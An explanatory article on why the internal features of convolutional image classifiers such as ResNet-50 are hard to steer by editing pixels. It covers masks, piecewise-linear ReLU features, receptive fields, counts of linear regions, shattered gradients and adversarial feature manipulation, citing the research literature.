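# Why the features that decide an image classifier's answer are hard to control through its pixels

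## What does it mean to guide an image classifier through its pixels?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Engineers train it on many labelled pictures instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers (its weights) until it labels most of the pictures correctly. From about 2012 the standard design was the convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across the image, then more filters across the results, through many layers.

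Whoever trains an image classifier often knows more than the label. A radiologist, for example, knows that the diagnosis should depend on the lung and not on the lettering in the corner of the film. The trainer can express this knowledge by marking pixels, the only part of the system that a person can see and point at. But the classifier's last step picks the label using only a much shorter list of numbers that the earlier layers compute, and it is not obvious how marking a region of the image should change those numbers.

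### The extractor and the head

The sizes are easiest to follow in one network, the fifty-layer ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained their networks on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue.

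| Stage in ResNet-50 | Shape | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| Last map of features | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Final features, after averaging over the 49 positions | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Class scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The design is still used. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) lists the same final steps for the ResNet-50 it applies to telescope images.

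A *feature* is a number that the network computes internally from the image, and the *final features* are the 2,048 that reach the last layer. The part of the network before the last layer is the *feature extractor* φ, which turns an image x into the list of final features z = φ(x). The last layer, the *classifier head*, is linear. For each class k, it multiplies every final feature by a weight and adds up the results.

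$$s_k = b_k + w_{k,1}z_1 + w_{k,2}z_2 + \dots + w_{k,2048}z_{2048}$$

The raw score $s_k$ is the *logit* of class k, and $b_k$ is a constant. A fixed formula, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The image affects these probabilities only through the logits.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) use this same split in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, dividing a network into what they call a deep feature extractor and a linear decision layer. In ResNet-50, the linear layer needs about 2 million multiplications per image (2,048 × 1,000), while He and colleagues put the whole network at 3.8 billion. Nearly all of the computation therefore happens in the feature extractor, before the linear layer computes its simple weighted sums.

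The final features also come without names. Wong and colleagues tested how much people can make of them: they gave annotators pictures illustrating five features that a network uses for some undisclosed class, along with the weights, and asked which of three photographs the network would match most strongly to that class. With an ordinary head the annotators were right 35.6% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. (They did much better, 63%, with a head that Wong and colleagues had rebuilt to use only a few features per class.)

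### Why a pixel is not a column

Some models are easy to control through their inputs. Suppose a linear model predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of dying from a table with columns for age, asthma, blood pressure and so on. A doctor who distrusts the asthma column can delete it, fix its weight at a chosen value, or prevent the training procedure from using it. Each of these changes applies to every patient, because the column always records whether the patient has asthma.

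People do this in practice. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for editing generalised additive models. These are more flexible than linear models because each column gets its own curve instead of a single weight, but the prediction is still a plain sum.

$$\text{risk score} = \text{constant} + f_{\text{age}}(\text{age}) + f_{\text{asthma}}(\text{asthma}) + \dots$$

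Since the contributions are simply added together, an editor can redraw one curve without changing the others. Their pneumonia model, with 14,199 patients and 46 columns, had picked up the pattern that asthma *lowers* the risk of death, probably because asthmatic patients received care earlier. They removed the effect. The model also gave patients over 100 a risk similar to that of people thirty years younger, so they raised the curve there to its level just below age 100. Overall accuracy on the validation patients fell by 0.0004, and the edit affected 28 patients, two of whom became false alarms. This is a very clear account of what an intervention did. One of the data scientists they interviewed, who works in finance, described a legal compliance team that decides which columns go into the model.

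Even a table doesn't give complete control over a concept. Wang and colleagues point out that the edit for the very old mostly affected women, because women live longer. If a modeller deletes the asthma column and retrains, another column that correlates with asthma may bring back part of the effect. Still, the doctor knows the meaning of what she is adjusting and can see the effect of changing it.

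Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put tables and images at opposite extremes because a variable such as age or number of past strokes is meaningful alone, while a single pixel isn't. They ask, more or less rhetorically, whether anyone would find a classifier of natural images interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

The pixel in row 80 and column 112 may show a beak in one photograph, a leaf in the next and empty sky in a third. If the photographer had stood half a step to the left, the beak would have fallen on other pixels. Deleting this pixel from every image therefore removes three of the 150,528 input numbers, but it doesn't remove any particular concept, such as beaks. Nor can we fix the pixel's weight, because it has no weight of its own. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, each covering 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, which makes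 9,408 weights, and the network reuses those weights all over the image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) remark in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that such networks have no explicit mechanism for matching an eye in one picture to an eye in another. Any such matching happens implicitly, in the features.

When all the images line up, however, a pixel can behave much like a column in a table. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made toy images of 5 × 5 pixels in which one of two valid rules for the class was whether the four corners shared a colour, and "top left corner" means the same thing in every image. Scans from one machine, with a stamp always in the same place, are presumably somewhat similar. But no single list of important pixels works for ordinary photographs. Ross and colleagues decline to use one shared list because, when a decision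 rule is non-linear, many inputs matter only in the context of a particular example.

### Two birds and a box

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) train a classifier to tell Indigo Buntings from Blue Grosbeaks. They took the photographs from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, and chose this pair because the dataset's attribute lists could not separate them. They treat the two species as visually identical except for the beak, which is bigger and heavier in the grosbeak. They mark the beak with a small square wherever it is visible, and this square is the human hint. Their bird network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, so it is much smaller than ResNet-50, but it divides into extractor and head in the same way.

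The grosbeak and the bunting differ in more than their beaks. The Oklahoma Department of Wildlife Conservation's *Wild Double Take* lists the grosbeak at about 7 inches and the bunting at 5 to 6, and says the grosbeak also has a longer tail and reddish wing bars. eBird's *Blue Grosbeak* mentions the wing bars too, but mainly advises looking for the enormous bill. Tao and Shokri crop each photograph to the bird and resize it, which should remove most of the difference in body size but leaves the wing bars visible. So a network could classify these birds correctly while hardly using the beak.

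For the purposes of control, a *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the decision rule that exploits such a cue, which does well on test images resembling the training set but fails when conditions change. Its examples include a network that recognised cows on grass but failed on cows elsewhere. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

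Wing bars don't fit that description very well, since grosbeaks have them from one photograph to the next. They are a different reason from the one in the box. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging. To get a clear-cut shortcut, Tao and Shokri had to add one themselves. In some experiments they pasted a green square into the bunting photographs and a red square into the grosbeak photographs, at random places. The square's colour then identifies the species throughout training but is no help on a photograph without a square.

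The box on the beak is an example of a *rationale mask*, a human annotation that marks which pixels should or should not matter for the label. Tao and Shokri mark the pixels that contain the reason for the label, while Ross and colleagues mark the pixels that should be irrelevant. Ross and colleagues' annotation is a matrix of zeros and ones with a row for each image and a column for each input number, so at ResNet-50's input size each row would have 150,528 entries. Because each image has its own row, the mask can follow the beak from image to image, which avoids the problem with pixel (80, 112).

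A mask still marks only where a feature is, not which feature matters. The square on the beak includes the beak's colour, the light on it and perhaps some background, and nothing in it singles out size. A beak looks heavy compared with the head, most of which is outside the square. Tao and Shokri assume that the marked region is enough to explain the label, which seems a substantial assumption for beak size. The annotator may also draw the box badly, a possibility that Ross and colleagues allow for in their design.

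### Editing, masking and penalising

A person who has a box can try several different things with it, and these are easy to confuse because they all start from pixels.

One way is to edit the image's content while keeping the picture believable. For example, someone could paint a grosbeak's beak onto a bunting, or retouch the red square so that the leaves behind it seem to continue. The editor is testing or exploiting how the trained extractor responds to the new picture. The edit doesn't change the network's weights, so it affects only that picture, unless the editor later adds altered pictures to the training set.

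Masking is a cruder method that covers a region with grey, blur or noise, without trying to keep the image realistic. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian and recorded the output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the ball still in view the top label became "tennis ball". With the birds, one could grey out the coloured squares, or everything except the beak. But the network still requires all 150,528 input numbers, so masking gives the covered pixels new values instead of deleting them as a modeller would delete a column. The extractor processes these values like any others.

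Penalising reliance on chosen pixels leaves the image alone and changes the training instead. Ross and colleagues add a term to the training objective that grows whenever the output is sensitive to pixels the mask rules out. They measure sensitivity by the *input gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when each pixel changes very slightly. In outline:

training objective = errors on the labels + λ × (sensitivity to the ruled-out pixels)²

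where λ sets how much the second part counts. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) presents the mask in this scheme as a user's feedback on the model's explanation, which training then passes back into the weights. If it works, the benefit lasts, and nobody has to draw boxes on new photographs. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to outright removal because a human mask may be imprecise, and removal would throw away good pixels along with the bad.

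Tao and Shokri's own method instead uses the box to adjust features between the extractor and the head, partly because they consider pixels "less semantically meaningful". The method therefore intervenes inside the network, even though the hint is a box drawn on the image.

### What the claim is

The claim is that, for ordinary photographs and an ordinary convolutional classifier, a person who knows which part or property of the picture should matter has no simple operation on the pixels that makes the network rely on that property and leaves its behaviour otherwise unchanged. Control here means control that is directed and meaningful. It is directed if it changes the features the person had in mind, rather than just any features. It is meaningful if it corresponds to something like "beak size" and keeps that meaning from one photograph to the next.

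In a trained network with fixed weights, the image x determines every final feature, z = φ(x), and therefore every logit. Geirhos and colleagues describe image changes too small to see that can completely derail a prediction, and decision rules that rely on a single predictive pixel and ignore all the other evidence. It is therefore possible, and often easy, to change the output by editing the pixels.

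What's hard is moving the right thing. With only two classes, the decision depends on the difference between two logits:

$$s_{\text{grosbeak}} - s_{\text{bunting}} = \text{constant} + \sum_{j=1}^{2048} (w_{\text{grosbeak},j} - w_{\text{bunting},j})\, z_j$$

Someone who repaints the beak wants to change whichever terms in that sum respond to beak size. In the hospital table, switching asthma from 1 to 0 changes one term. A beak that covers 20 × 20 pixels is 1,200 input numbers, and repainting it can change all 2,048 terms at once, including any that respond to the beak's size and those that respond to its colour or to the edge of the paint. If the label then flips from bunting to grosbeak, you can't tell from the flip alone which terms caused it.

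## How do the layers turn pixels into the features that decide the class?

Repainting a beak can change every final feature because dozens of layers of arithmetic connect each feature to the same pixels. Most of the steps are weighted sums, and the others either replace negative numbers with zero or keep the largest of a few numbers. Zeroing and picking the largest make a pixel's effect depend on the rest of the picture, whereas the effect of a column in the hospital table never depends on the other columns.

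### Convolution, ReLU and pooling

A convolutional layer computes weighted sums over small patches. Its input is a grid with several numbers at each position, which for the first layer are the three colours. A filter with weights w and a constant c produces, at position (i, j), the number

$$u_{i,j} = c + \sum_{a,b,d} w_{a,b,d}\; x_{i+a,\,j+b,\,d}$$

where a and b run over the patch and d over the numbers at each position. The layer then moves the filter along and computes the same sum with the same weights on the next patch. The results form a new grid, the *feature map* of that filter. The 64 filters in the first layer of ResNet-50 move two pixels at a time, so each map has 112 × 112 positions and the layer puts out 802,816 numbers, over five times as many as there are in the image.

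The next step is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$$

If a filter gives a positive sum where dark turns to bright and a negative sum where bright turns to dark, setting negative sums to zero leaves only the dark-to-bright edges.

*Max-pooling* keeps the largest number in a small neighbourhood of a feature map, such as 3 × 3 positions, and discards the other numbers and the exact position of the largest. Zeiler and Fergus note that this step has no inverse. To trace a response back to the pixels, they had to record which position held the maximum in each neighbourhood, and this record differs for each image. ResNet-50 uses max-pooling only once, near the start. The averaging over 49 positions at its end is another weighted sum, and so are its *skip connections*, which add the input of a block of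 layers to the block's output.

A deep network repeats these steps, each layer working on the results of the one before. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a chain of functions,

$$x \;\to\; f_1 \;\to\; g_1 \;\to\; f_2 \;\to\; g_2 \;\to\; \dots \;\to\; f_L \;\to\; g_L \;\to\; f_{\text{out}} \;\to\; F(x)$$

in which every f is a set of weighted sums and every g is a non-linear step such as the ReLU.

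### What the non-linear steps change

Suppose someone removed every g from that chain. Two layers in a row would then compute

$$W_2(W_1 x + c_1) + c_2 = (W_2 W_1)\,x + (W_2 c_1 + c_2)$$

and the product $W_2 W_1$ is a single matrix. A third layer would merge into it in the same way, and so would a fiftieth. All of ResNet-50's feature extractor would collapse into one table of 2,048 × 150,528 fixed weights, about 308 million. Multiplying that table by the head would leave one weight per input number and class, the same for every photograph. A trainer could then set the "goldfish" weights of pixel (80, 112) to zero, as the doctor does with the asthma column. (It would do little good, since the pixel shows something different each time.)

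Such a classifier would also be inaccurate. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) reports 40% accuracy on it for a linear baseline, while residual networks (networks with skip connections) easily reach twice that.

With the ReLUs back in place, something of the single table survives, but only for one image at a time. A ReLU multiplies its input by a gate, which is 1 if the input is positive and 0 if it isn't. Once the image is fixed, so are all the gates. Writing $D_l(x)$ for the matrix that applies the gates of layer l, the final features are

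$$z(x) = D_L(x)\,W_L \cdots D_2(x)\,W_2\,D_1(x)\,W_1\,x + b(x) = A(x)\,x + b(x)$$

Max-pooling fits the same formula because, for a given image, it copies one entry from each neighbourhood. Montúfar and colleagues describe how to find the weights for any example by running it through the network and recording which linear piece each layer used.

The matrix A(x) has one row for each final feature and one column for each input number. Its entries are the input gradients of the features. As long as a change to the image doesn't flip a gate or change which value a maximum selects, A stays the same and the formula is exact. When a gate flips, A generally changes. The features are therefore a *piecewise linear* function of the image. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains that this holds because a chain of piecewise linear functions is also piecewise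 linear. Networks that use smooth curves instead of ReLUs have no exactly linear pieces, but their slopes also depend on the image.

### A network with four pixels

All of this happens in a network small enough to work out by hand. Take an image of four pixels in a row, $x_1$ to $x_4$, where a larger number means a brighter pixel. The first layer has two filters, each covering two neighbouring pixels:

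$$r_i = \text{ReLU}(x_{i+1} - x_i), \qquad f_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i - x_{i+1}), \qquad i = 1, 2, 3$$

So r measures a rise in brightness from left to right, and f measures a fall. The second layer combines a rise with the fall that comes right after it, and max-pooling keeps the larger result:

$$h_i = \text{ReLU}(r_i + f_{i+1} - 1), \quad i = 1, 2 \qquad\qquad z = \max(h_1, h_2)$$

The number $h_1$ is positive when the rise into pixel 2 and the fall after it add up to more than 1, which happens when pixel 2 is a bright bar on a dark background. The number $h_2$ works the same way for pixel 3, so the feature z detects a bright bar in either place.

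Take the image (0, 1, 0, 0). The brightness rises by 1 into pixel 2 and falls by 1 after it, so $r_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 1$, and $h_1 = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Around pixel 3 there is neither a rise into it nor a fall after it, so $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, and z = 1. With these gates, the feature is

$$z = (x_2 - x_1) + (x_2 - x_3) - 1 = -x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 - 1$$

and brightening pixel 2 by 0.1 raises z by 0.2.

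If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the image becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). Then $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1, so z is again 1, but its formula is now $-x_2 + 2x_3 - x_4 - 1$. Brightening pixel 2 by 0.1 now lowers z by 0.1, because it makes the background next to the bar less dark. In the evenly bright image (1, 1, 1, 1), $h_1$ and $h_2$ both stay at zero when pixel 2 changes slightly, so z doesn't change.

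| Image | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | z | Weights A(x) on pixels 1 to 4 | b(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1, **+2**, −1, 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, **−1**, +2, −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, **0**, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1, **+2**, −1, 0 | −1 |

Even for a single image, the slope is constant only over a limited range. As pixel 2 brightens from 0 in the image (0, 0, 1, 0), the feature z falls steadily from 1 and reaches 0 when pixel 2 is as bright as pixel 3, because the bar is then two pixels wide. Beyond that point, pixel 2 begins to stand out as a bar of its own, and z rises with a slope of +2, returning to 1 when pixel 2 reaches 1.5. So whether brightening pixel 2 counts for or against a bar depends on the rest of the image and on how much pixel 2 changes.

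Could a cleverer choice of fixed weights avoid this? For this task it couldn't. With any fixed weights plus a constant, the scores of (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) must add up to the same total as the scores of (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), because both pairs contain the same pixels in total. The two narrow bars therefore can't both score higher than both the wide band and the blank image. The ReLU network manages it, with 1 and 1 against 0 and 0. If we take out its ReLUs and replace the maximum by an average, it becomes

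$$z_{\text{linear}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_4) - 1$$

where pixel 2 always has the weight ½, and the wide band outscores both bars. The image-dependent weights are what make it possible to recognise a bar in more than one place.

The last image in the table is the first one with every pixel half a unit brighter. The filters only measure differences between pixels, so z is still 1. Three different images now have the same feature value, which matters when setting a feature by editing the image. The name "bar detector" is also slightly inaccurate. The image (0, 2, 2, 2) has one steep edge and no bar, but the rise of 2 is enough to give z = 1.

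### How much of the picture a feature depends on

In the four-pixel network, each r or f depends on two pixels, each h on three and z on all four. The region of pixels that can affect a feature is its *receptive field*, which grows with every layer. After n layers of k × k filters that move one position at a time, the field is 1 + n(k − 1) pixels wide, so twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters give a field 41 pixels wide. If a layer moves its filters two positions at a time, each later layer widens the field by twice as much. ResNet-50's final features are averages over the whole grid, so any pixel in the photograph can affect them.

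Some pixels in the field affect the feature much more than others. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures this influence by the input gradient. In the paper's simplest case, a stack of layers with no ReLUs and all weights equal to one, a pixel's influence equals the number of paths from it to the feature. With filters two pixels wide and four layers, the five pixels in the field have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. With twenty layers, the central pixel has 184,756 paths and each outermost pixel still has one.

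These are the binomial coefficients, which approach the bell curve as n grows. Luo and colleagues show that other weights give a similar bell shape, including random ones if one looks at the variance of the influence. For uniform filters of width k, the standard deviation of the bell is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

After twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters, a unit's theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but most of the influence comes from pixels near the center. If all the filter weights are equal, that influence has a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels. The region with most of the influence, called the *effective receptive field*, grows only with the square root of the depth, so it takes up a shrinking share of the theoretical field as layers are added.

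The proof is for linear networks, and extending it to ReLUs requires the simplifying assumption that the gates are independent of the weights. A pixel's influence depends on the image, so the results are averages over many inputs. In simulations, the effective size grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Luo and colleagues also trained a residual network to label every pixel of street scenes. Units in its top layer had theoretical fields of 505 × 505 pixels, but their effective fields were about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it, when they covered 7% of the theoretical area.

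A number in the last feature map depends mainly on the area around its own position, so a box drawn on a bird's beak still picks out some positions more than others. But an effective field 150 pixels across would have about forty times the area of a 20 × 20 beak, and the averaging step then mixes all the positions together. The measurement also covers only very slight changes to the pixels. A distant pixel with almost no gradient can still matter if someone changes it a lot, as pixel 2 did once it became brighter than the bar beside it.

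### How many linear pieces there are

The four-pixel network has a few formulas for z. A real network has many more, and researchers have tried to count them, usually by counting *linear regions*. *AffineLens* (2026) defines a linear region as the largest connected set of inputs on which a single linear formula (with its constant) holds. In the table above, the first and last images are in the same region, and each of the other two is in its own.

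Since every ReLU is either on or off, a network with N of them can have at most $2^N$ linear regions. Montúfar and colleagues showed that deep networks can have a very large number of regions with few units. Their argument uses folding. The function that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(|x_1|, |x_2|)$ folds the plane twice, so that its four quarters lie on top of one another. Whatever the later layers compute on the folded plane applies to all four quarters, and each further fold multiplies the number of copies. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates their construction as giving $p^{n_0(L-1)}$ regions for $n_0$ inputs and depth L, where p is the width of the layers divided by $n_0$ and rounded down, so the count grows exponentially with depth. With two inputs and five hidden layers of eight units, each layer multiplies the count by $4^2$, so 40 units produce 1,048,576 regions.

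That is how many regions a network can have if someone chooses its weights to produce them. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found far fewer in practice. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they proved that for random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. Each unit adds a boundary where its input crosses zero. To add many boundaries along the same line, its input would have to cross zero many times, which rarely happens with random weights. As an illustration, they took a known construction that draws a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth using only 3n + 4 units, and showed that a little random noise on the weights destroys most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had argued, correctly, that their regions survive small enough changes to the weights, but they also conceded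 that the chance of landing on such weights may be very small.

Training doesn't change the number of regions much, at least in the networks Hanin and Rolnick tried. These were fully connected (every unit takes input from the whole previous layer) and learned to read handwritten digits with 95 to 98% accuracy. The number of regions along a line started almost equal to the number of units, dipped early in training and recovered. On a plane through three images of digits, a network with 192 units had around 40,000 regions, roughly the square of 192.

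In their second paper, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number of regions per unit of volume. When there are more units than inputs, the bound is

$$\frac{(T \cdot \text{number of units})^{n_0}}{n_0!}$$

where T is a constant that doesn't depend directly on the depth. Leaving T aside, their estimate for the 40-unit network with two inputs is 40²/2 = 800 regions, against the million that are possible. They also tried to push the count up by making a network memorise random labels for random points, a task on which more regions should help. The count rose, but only by a small factor.

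These functions can still be complex. The small counts come from one- and two-dimensional slices, and the exponent in the bound is the number of inputs. For 192 units and the 784 pixels of a digit image, the second paper's bound is $2^{192}$, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is no lower than the worst case. The proof also doesn't cover convolutional networks, because it requires that no two connections share a weight. Hanin and Rolnick believed that similar results hold for convolutional and residual networks but hadn't checked the details. ResNet-50 has about nine million ReLUs, so if the rule for lines carries over, a straight line through two photographs would cross about nine million boundaries.

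Newer work on trained networks mostly fits this account, though the networks are still tiny. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) followed a network with three layers of 64 units on an artificial dataset. The number of regions only about doubled, from 4,113 at the start to 8,579 after 100 passes through the data, and accuracy didn't always rise with it. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) compared networks of five layers with four units each and found more regions in those with skip connections, even before training.

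*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) instead counts the areas of a slice of input space in which the predicted label stays the same. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had on average between 2 and 20 such areas. The label can evidently stay the same while the weights behind it change many times, so someone who edits an image and watches only the label will miss most of what happens to the features.

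### How different the weights are from one image to the next

How hard a network is to control depends more on how similar its weights are for two different images than on how many regions it has. If A(x) were nearly the same in every region, even millions of boundaries would hardly matter, and a trainer could treat the weights as fixed. In the four-pixel network, the rows for the two bars, (−1, 2, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 2, −1), have a correlation of −2/3, so a change that helps one tends to hurt the other.

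Balduzzi and colleagues calculated this similarity for deep networks with random starting weights. A pixel affects the output through many paths, and a path counts only if every ReLU along it is on. They assume that each image switches on half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both of two given images. Then, at each layer, only half of the units that are on for the first image are also on for the second. After L layers, the share of paths that the two images have in common, and with it the correlation between their gradients, is

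$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

At ten layers, the correlation between the gradients at two different inputs is below 0.001. Balduzzi and colleagues call these gradients *shattered*. They plotted the gradient of a test network with a single input number as that number increased. With one hidden layer, the plot resembled a random walk, where each value is near the last. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the gradient at one input gave practically no information about the gradient at the next.

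Skip connections help a lot because they provide paths around the ReLUs. If the network also uses batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's numbers), the correlation shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer residual network, the predicted correlation is 0.1, or 0.7 if the designer also divides what each block adds by ten. Convolutional networks behaved as the theory predicts on CIFAR-10 images. At 50 layers, the plain network's gradients had lost their structure, while the residual network's had clearly kept some.

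This is compatible with the finding that skip connections create more linear regions. A network can have many boundaries between regions with only a slight change of weights at each, and skip connections may well produce that pattern.

The shattering result describes networks before training, which is its main weakness for guiding a trained classifier. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but their formulas don't give the amount, so the result doesn't justify claiming that the pixel weights of a trained ResNet-50 are noise. It is safer to conclude that the weights differ from image to image, and that nothing in the network's design forces a particular pixel's weight to keep the same sign.

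The classifier head, by contrast, uses the same weights for every photograph. Final feature 17, for example, always has the same weight in the "goldfish" logit. This makes some questions easy to answer in terms of features that are hard to answer in terms of pixels. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) asked how far an image's features must move before the label changes, using a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 with 64 final features. In feature space this is a convex problem, so standard methods are sure to find the shortest distance. The problem may become non-convex when the search has to go through the extractor to the pixels, and the search can then get stuck on an answer that isn't the best one.

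### What the features respond to at different depths

The piecewise formulas describe how the features change with the pixels, but they don't explain what the features have to do with beaks or dogs. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus published one of the first detailed studies of this, using an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet. For a sample of feature maps, they found the nine images that produced the strongest responses in each map and traced those responses back to the pixels responsible.

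Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. Layer 4 was more specific to the classes, with maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responded to whole objects in various poses, such as keyboards and dogs. However, pictures of only the nine strongest responses can make a feature seem more selective than it is, because they leave out whatever activates it more weakly. The features also didn't always correspond to the object in the photograph. The nine patches that most strongly activated one map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but tracing the responses back to the pixels showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

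The deeper features also depended less on exact position. When Zeiler and Fergus shifted or enlarged an image slightly, the first layer's features changed a lot and the top layer's changed much less. This is very useful for recognition, but it also means that a fixed set of pixels doesn't correspond to a fixed set of deep features.

Zeiler and Fergus then tested whether the network treats the same body part alike in different pictures. They covered one part, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs and compared how the features changed from dog to dog, using a score that is lower when the changes are more alike. In layer 5, the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the eyes and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random patches, so the features had something like a shared response to an eye. In layer 7, just before the class scores, the eyes and nose scored 0.068 to 0.069 and random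 patches 0.073, a difference well within the spread of the measurements. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds. Five dogs are too few for a firm conclusion, but in this test the link between a body part and a consistent change in the features was clearest in the middle of the network and had mostly faded in the layer used to compute the class scores.

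## Can a chosen feature be set by changing the image?

There is an obvious objection to the claim that a classifier's features are hard to control through its pixels. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute the input gradients A(x) for a photograph. A computer can then move every pixel a little in the helpful direction, recompute the gradients for the new image and repeat. This is gradient descent, the procedure that engineers use to train networks, except that here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. If feature 17 of a bunting photograph is 0.2 and someone would like it to be 1.5, the search minimises

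$$(z_{17}(x) - 1.5)^2$$

and it will usually succeed. Researchers have used searches like this to push thousands of features at once to almost any values they chose. So the objection is correct about the numbers. The trouble is that the resulting pictures rarely show anything like a bigger beak.

### More pixels than features

In ResNet-50, a small change δ to the image changes the final features by

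$$\Delta z = A(x)\,\delta$$

as long as no gate flips. This gives 2,048 equations for 150,528 unknowns, so the changes that leave every final feature where it was form a space of at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 dimensions. (In the four-pixel network, brightening all the pixels equally is a change of this kind.)

Suppose also that no row of A(x) is a combination of the other rows, which mathematicians call full rank. Then the equations have a solution for any Δz, including one that raises feature 17 and holds the other 2,047 features still. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is

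$$\delta_{\min} = A^{\top}(A A^{\top})^{-1}\,\Delta z$$

and every other solution is $\delta_{\min}$ plus some change that affects no feature at all.

In theory, then, it is easy to move one feature alone, which repainting a beak can't do. But $\delta_{\min}$ is a weighted sum of the rows of A(x), so its appearance depends on the input gradients for that photograph, and nothing in the formula makes it look like a change to the beak. One of the other solutions may look like a heavier beak, but a great many look like static, and all of them satisfy the equations.

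The smallest solution also tends to spread over the whole picture. Ignoring the other features, we could raise feature 17 by moving every input number by the same small amount, each in the direction that raises the feature. The 20 × 20 beak holds only 1,200 input numbers, so if its weights are of average size, changing the beak alone would require moving each number about 125 times as far for the same effect. Changing the whole photograph by two brightness levels out of 255, which nobody would notice, would do as much as changing the beak by 250 levels. The beak's weights may well be larger than average, but unless they were enormously larger, a search for the smallest change would still alter the rest of the picture.

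The assumption that A(x) has full rank can fail. Each of ResNet-50's final features is an average of ReLU outputs at 49 positions. If a feature is zero at all of them, its row in A(x) is normally all zeros, and no very slight change to the image will raise it. A(x) also differs between photographs, so the search has to start again for each one.

### A car with the features of a dog

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image that makes a network give the wrong label. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) targeted the network's features instead of its label. They took two unrelated photographs, a source and a guide, and searched for an image whose features at a chosen layer were as close as possible to the guide's. They limited how far each colour value could move from the source, usually to 10 levels out of 255.

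The main experiments used Caffenet, an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet, in which 4,096 final features feed the last layer. Each of 100 random pairs of photographs had a source, which was altered, and a guide, whose features the altered image was meant to match. The network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. On average, the alteration reduced the distance between the source's features and the guide's to about 12% of its original value. Two statistical tests placed the altered image's features among those of natural photographs. People looking at the altered image still saw the source, with no visible trace of the guide. In one example, an altered photograph of a car had almost the same features as a photograph of a dog.

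A search over pixels can control the feature values very closely. But suppose one of those features responds to floppy ears in natural photographs. Its value is high in the altered picture of the car, even though the picture contains no ears. A feature's value is evidence about a picture's content only for the kinds of pictures on which someone has checked the connection, and the search soon produces pictures of other kinds.

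Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. With orthonormal random weights, a common type, the search matched the guide image's features as closely as it did in the trained network. So setting features successfully doesn't show that they represent anything, or that the person setting them has found a concept.

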